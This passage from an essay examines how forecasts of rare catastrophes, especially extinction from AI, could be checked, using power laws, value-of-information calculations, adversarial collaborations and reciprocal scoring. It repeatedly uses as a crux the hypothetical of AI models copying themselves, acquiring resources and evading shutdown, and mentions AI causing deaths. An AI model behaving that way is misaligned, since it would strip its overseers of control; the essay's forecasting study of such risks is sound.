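Even if the power law is exactly right, this figure is very uncertain. An estimate of a from 100 wars has a standard error of about 0.05, so anything from 0.4 to 0.6 is plausible. A billion-death war would come once in about 400 years if a is 0.4, and once in about 2,500 if it is 0.6. The predictions differ much less over the first tenfold increase in deaths, with wars becoming 2.5 times as rare if a is 0.4 and 4 times as rare if it is 0.6. A forecaster could do well on wars of ordinary size with either value.

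The larger assumption is that the pattern continues to the extreme, and for extinction it almost certainly doesn't. With a at 0.5, about 71% (1/√2) of the wars that kill at least half of humanity would kill everyone. There is no reason to believe this. The last survivors would include people on remote islands and others far from any fighting, and killing them would take something quite different from a larger war.

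How far people can trust the pattern below that point depends on the danger. The pattern is most trustworthy for asteroids, because astronomers can look for the large ones directly and the physics of an impact is well understood, though nobody has seen how a modern society copes with a large impact. People can learn little from the record of natural epidemics about a pathogen that someone designed to spread and kill. Most wars in the record involved only conventional weapons, so they are a poor guide to the size of a nuclear war, and there is no such record for AI.

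The 1975 reactor study gives a similar series of estimates for increasingly severe accidents. Rasmussen's team put the yearly chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor, of an accident with at least 10 early deaths at 1 in 3 million, and of one with at least 1,000 at 1 in 100 million. Counting meltdowns tests only the first estimate. The others also depend on how much radioactivity escapes, which way the wind blows and how quickly people leave, and those calculations could be badly wrong even if the meltdown rate were exactly right.

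NASA officials made a worse extrapolation before the Challenger disaster. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. On one flight the erosion was a third as deep as a cut that had made a ring fail in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood why the damage was worse on some flights than on others. Without that understanding, officials had no reason to expect the next erosion to stay within the range they had already seen.

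A contest on several hundred rare events would test premise 3 without this kind of extrapolation, because it would score small probabilities directly. Suppose the XPT's experts entered and gave probabilities ten times too high, while the superforecasters were about right. That would be a good reason to trust the superforecasters more on rare events of the kinds in the contest. It would justify dividing the experts' 3% for extinction from AI by ten only if whatever made them exaggerate the chance of coups and bank failures had also shaped their view of AI, which the contest couldn't establish.

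## Records built from earlier questions on which forecasters disagree

A contest on coups and bank failures needs hundreds of questions because the probabilities are so small, and its results may have little to do with AI. But people who disagree about extinction from AI also disagree about earlier events, such as testers finding an AI system that can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Many of these events have moderate probabilities, and forecasts of them can be checked within a few years. A record built from such forecasts might need far fewer outcomes, and it would concern the danger in dispute.

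### How many outcomes it takes

Suppose two forecasters give 40% and 10% to each of a series of independent events, and 10% is right. An event that doesn't happen favours the lower forecast by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5 to 1, and an event that happens favours the higher one by 4 to 1. On average, each question therefore raises the logarithm of the likelihood ratio by

0.9 × ln 1.5 − 0.1 × ln 4 ≈ 0.226.

A ratio of 20 to 1 has a logarithm of about 3, so it takes about 13 questions on average. If the forecasters say 1% and 0.1% instead, and the lower figure is right, the average gain is only 0.0067 and it takes about 445 questions. (The earlier figure of 331 assumed that none of the events happened.)

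Thirteen questions won't always be enough. The ratio reaches 20 to 1 only if at most one of the 13 events happens, which has a 62% chance. There is a 13% chance that three or more happen, in which case the ratio favors the wrong forecaster.

Being right about the earlier events also has to go with being right about extinction. Take an outsider who is undecided between the XPT's medians for extinction from AI, 0.38% and 3%. The outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that whoever is right about the earlier events is also right about extinction, and an 80% chance that the two are unrelated. If the record favours the lower forecaster by 20 to 1, the outsider's confidence in 0.38% rises from 50% to

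0.2 × 20/21 + 0.8 × 0.5 ≈ 59%.

No number of further questions could raise it above 60%. If the outsider had been sure of the connection, 13 questions could have raised it to 95%.

### What an answer is worth

A crux is an earlier question whose answer would change someone's estimate of a later, larger event. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues rate cruxes by value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to improve their estimate of the later event.

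In their example, Alice puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the chance that an AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. Alice's estimate of catastrophe will rise to 28% if that happens and fall to 15.7% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two revised estimates must average 20%, because anyone who expects the evidence to raise their estimate on average should already have raised it.

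With an estimate of 20%, Alice expects a logarithmic score of about 0.500 on the catastrophe question. Learning the answer to the crux would move her estimate to either 28%, with an expected score of 0.593, or 15.7%, with an expected score of 0.435. The average, weighted by the probability of each answer, is 0.490, so the value of information is about 0.010. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would reduce the expected score to zero, so the crux provides about 2% of the information Alice lacks. This makes it about as good as the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found for people worried about AI.

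### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. Eleven were "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were mainly AI safety researchers. The organisers defined "existential catastrophe" as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

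The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side learned to summarise the other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly changed. The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three cited increased government and public attention to AI risk.

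A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary took this as a bad sign for the concerned side. The commenter wrote that if a complicated argument can't persuade smart people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the usual doubts about complicated arguments. This worry is reasonable, but it assumes the superforecasters' records show that they can judge arguments about events unlike any they have forecast.

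The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, and participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them. They spent about an hour on each of four questions that were worded more carefully. The best question for bringing the two sides together was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

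Rosenberg and colleagues calculated how much this question would narrow the gap between each sceptic and each concerned participant. The table shows the middle pair of the 121, two people they call Blake and Yael.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that testers reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Current estimate of catastrophe | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
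| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

They expect the answer to narrow the gap by about 5%, or 1.2 percentage points, based on a logarithmic measure of disagreement. Weighting the last two gaps by the pair's combined probability of 22% for the event instead gives about 1.0 point.

Even that small narrowing depends on whose probabilities one uses. Blake's estimate will barely change, so the gap will narrow only if Yael's falls. Under Yael's probabilities, Yael's two possible estimates average 22.9%, so the gap should stay at 22.7 points on average. Blake is 85% sure that the testers won't reach this conclusion and that Yael will therefore worry less, so under Blake's probabilities the gap should narrow by about 1.8 points on average.

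One reason the cruxes did so little is that the groups disagreed mostly about later decades. Both expected AI to outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, not far below the concerned group's 40%. But the sceptics' median year for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, so someone who thinks the danger lies centuries away won't learn much about it by 2030.

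### Questions that separate people but not their estimates

The groups often disagreed most about events that would not change their minds. The table gives each group's median forecasts for five events by 2030. Each figure is a separate median, so the estimates in a row don't have to average out as one person's would.

| Event by 2030 | Probability: concerned | Probability: sceptics | Concerned estimate of catastrophe if yes / if no | Sceptics' estimate if yes / if no |
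|---|---|---|---|---|
| US requires testing of AI systems before release | 80% | 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Testers find the abilities described above | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
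| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The question about testing rules would do the most to show who forecasts better. A yes would favour the concerned group by 8 to 1, and a no would favour the sceptics by 4.5 to 1. But neither answer would change the median estimate of catastrophe in either group. Forecasting the answer correctly would mainly show a good understanding of American politics.

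The question about the five researchers matters to only one side. If they don't halve their estimates, concerned participants will worry more but most sceptics won't react, so Rosenberg and colleagues expect this question to widen the gap between the two groups. For each group, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether people on its own side would change their minds. A record built from such questions would partly measure how well people predict their own colleagues.

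Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics in 2026. If that counts as a yes to the last question, it favours the sceptics by 2 to 1, whereas the XPT's results on AI progress favoured the experts. But it hardly affects the larger dispute, since each group's estimate would be nearly the same whether the answer was yes or no. Most of the other cruxes run until 2030, and the institute's summary leaves open how far their outcomes should change anyone's estimate for 2100.

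### What a sceptic can expect to learn

Sceptics would find it hard to name a likely event that would change their minds, however open-minded they are. Let U be the catastrophe and C a yes to the crux. The probability of U includes the cases in which both happen, so

P(U) ≥ P(C) × P(U given C),

and therefore

P(U given C) ≤ P(U) / P(C).

A forecaster who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.12% can give a probability of at most 0.12/20, or 0.6%, to an event that would raise that estimate to 20%. A decisive crux is therefore a rare event for this forecaster. If they thought the event more likely, their estimate of the catastrophe would already have to be higher.

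Someone at 20% could give a much higher probability, up to about 80%, to an event that would bring them down to 0.12%, because they think there is an 80% chance of no catastrophe. The concerned participants didn't name such an event. The closest was a theoretical solution to the problem of aligning AI with human goals, which would have lowered their median to 2%, but they gave it only a 5% chance by 2030.

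The limit is looser for the XPT's medians. A superforecaster whose estimate is 0.38% could assign a probability of up to about 12.7% to an event that would raise that estimate to the experts' 3%.

It also applies only to the sceptic's own expectations. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance that the testers would find those abilities, while the median concerned participant gave 25%. If the testers do find them, the result favours the concerned group by 25 to 1, and an outsider could reasonably raise their own estimate much more than the sceptics raise theirs. If the testers don't find them, the result favours the sceptics by only 1.3 to 1.

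A sceptic's estimate could also rise from 0.12% to 20% in steps, through three events that each multiplied it by 5.5. Each event could have a probability of up to 18%, given that the earlier ones had happened. The chance of all three would be at most 0.6%, but the first would be an ordinary event that organisers could score.

### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used steps like these to find better questions. A conditional tree is a diagram of events in which the probability of each depends on the ones before it. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking for events that would greatly change their estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming an earlier one had happened. The interviews produced 75 questions, and eight superforecasters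 judged how likely each event was and how it would affect their own estimates.

The researchers then compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the ten. Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

But the sites' questions are a weak basis for comparison. The most informative of them provided only 0.28% of the information that knowing for certain whether extinction will happen would provide. The most informative new question, about AI causing many deaths and governments responding badly, provided 6.3%. People usually choose questions for forecasting sites because they find the events interesting in themselves, so it isn't surprising that the answers have little bearing on extinction. The ranking of the new questions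 is also uncertain, because there were only eight judges and most of them were sceptical about AI risk.

These figures depend on people predicting how they would change their minds, which they may do badly. The adversarial collaboration asked twice about escalating "warning shots", incidents in which AI kills growing numbers of people. The concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe if the incidents happened was 37% in the ten-minute version and 17% in the more careful one. The 17% was lower than the group's estimate if the incidents didn't happen.

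A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the conditional-trees study argued that a warning shot could raise or lower estimates of AI risk. It would suggest that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it could also push governments into acting. Forecasters who don't say beforehand which effect they expect to be stronger can treat either outcome as support for the estimate they already have. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the questions resolve, whether people change their estimates as they said they would.

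### Scoring forecasters against one another

Reciprocal scoring, which the XPT used for dates after 2030, scores forecasts without using outcomes. Organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, argue that under the right conditions a forecaster's best strategy is to research the question and report an honest estimate.

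In one example, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and all three win a prize if their answers match. They could say zero without effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers would win if all three gave it, so they might settle on zero. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the modelling, and that modelling would lead them to the same number, their best choice is to do it too.

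The method therefore assumes that at least one forecaster will work hard whatever the others do, and that the others know it. It also assumes that careful research leads people to similar answers centred on the truth. Finally, it assumes that forecasters have no easier way than research to guess what the others will say, such as asking a friend in the other group.

Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on 1,284 people, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including oil prices and Covid-19 cases. Some competed for a prize for matching the outcomes, and others for matching the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. On the main measure, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat a group with no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which also covered the range of values people thought possible, those rewarded for matching superforecasters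 did slightly worse than those rewarded for matching outcomes.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters predicted each other's estimates of American Covid-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021. They did this once assuming no new policy and again for each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams reached similar conclusions, and the researchers think the resulting recommendations hold up well in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the government never adopted, so this study is weaker evidence of accuracy than the first.

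A serious objection to reciprocal scoring is that it can reward shared errors. A forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is 3%, but expects the other group's median to be 0.4%, will score best by reporting 0.4%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters have no reason to expect such a bias if everyone in the other group has a strong record. For extinction, that reply depends on premises 3 and 4, that people with good records on ordinary questions are also unbiased about very different ones. If reciprocal scoring depends on those premises, it can't be used to support them.

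In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that more effort makes forecasts of extinction from AI more accurate, because there is so little evidence to find. If they are right, forecasters who work harder may agree more without becoming more accurate.

Private knowledge causes a similar problem, because forecasters who have it do best to ignore it if the other group lacks it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding a certain article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams help when the knowledge is in an article, but the judgement an expert has developed over years of work is much harder to pass on.

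In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues propose asking forecasters for both their own estimate of a long-run event and their prediction of the other group's estimate. If organisers ask for both on questions that settle sooner, they can check whether people who predict their peers well also predict events well, though this would not test the method on extinction.

### What to publish in advance

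A researcher or funder who wants outcomes to count for or against their extinction estimate could publish a dated statement containing:

- the estimate itself, with a definition of extinction and a deadline;
- a list of earlier events that bear on it, with a probability for each;
- the probabilities that a named rival gives to the same events;
- the extinction estimate they would hold after each possible outcome.

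The rival should supply their own figures, because people easily misjudge what an opponent expects. Both sides should agree on the exact wording and on a judge they trust. In the adversarial collaboration, experts chosen by the concerned side were to judge one crux, about a theoretical solution to AI alignment. A sceptic could reasonably give their verdict little weight.

Blake's and Yael's figures show how an outsider could use such a statement. An outsider who gives their views equal weight starts with an estimate of about 11.6%. If the testers find the abilities in question, that result was 2.1 times as probable under Yael's forecast, so Yael's view gets about 68% of the weight. Averaging Yael's revised estimate of 30.5% and Blake's of 0.22% with those weights gives 20.7%. If the testers don't find them, Blake's view gets 55% of the weight and the outsider's estimate falls to 8.8%. An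 outsider who doubted that skill at forecasting the crux carries over to the catastrophe would give the record less weight.

One crux isn't enough, and several can be hard to combine. If testers find dangerous abilities in AI, it will probably also be writing better software, so counting both outcomes in full would count some of the evidence twice. Karger and colleagues' 2022 proposal recommends choosing events that are closely related to the long-run danger but only weakly related to each other. Even then, the statement should give estimates for the main combinations of outcomes, which the adversarial collaboration didn't ask for.

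Readers can check a forecaster's statement of how earlier events would change their estimate for contradictions as soon as it is published. If someone gives extinction a 5% chance, and gives a 50% chance to an event that would raise their estimate to 20%, they have contradicted themselves, because the last two figures imply at least a 10% chance of extinction. Some forecasters may find that no event before 2030 would change their estimate. That is coherent, but it means their record on those events can't support the estimate.

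### A funder's forecasts about its own grants

Open Philanthropy, which funded both the adversarial collaboration and the conditional-trees study, has published a very different kind of record. Its staff often attach predictions to the grants they recommend, and Prieto (2022) analysed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false.

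About half of the scored predictions came true, so the uncertainty term in Murphy's formula is about 0.25. The Brier score was 0.217 and the resolution 0.037, which leaves a calibration error of only

0.217 + 0.037 − 0.25 = 0.004.

The staff were therefore well calibrated overall but not very good at telling which predictions would come true. Prieto suggests that this is because they write most predictions in seconds or minutes. Their calibration was worse at the extremes. Predictions in the lowest group had an average probability of 6%, but 12% came true. Of the eight predictions above 90%, only slightly more than half came true.

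The record is also weakened because people usually score their own predictions, and hundreds were overdue for scoring. GiveWell, which recommends grants to charities, also had an incomplete record when it reviewed its own forecasts, with results for 198 of the 660 it had made between 2021 and 2023.

But even complete and independent scoring wouldn't make these forecasts a test of anyone's extinction estimate. Typical predictions gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by 2018, and an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant. The staff make such forecasts because they can help a funder choose grants. For a grant meant to reduce the risk of extinction, the staff could also write down how each outcome would change their estimate of that risk. For most predictions about hiring and renewals, the estimate would probably be the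 same whether or not the prediction came true.
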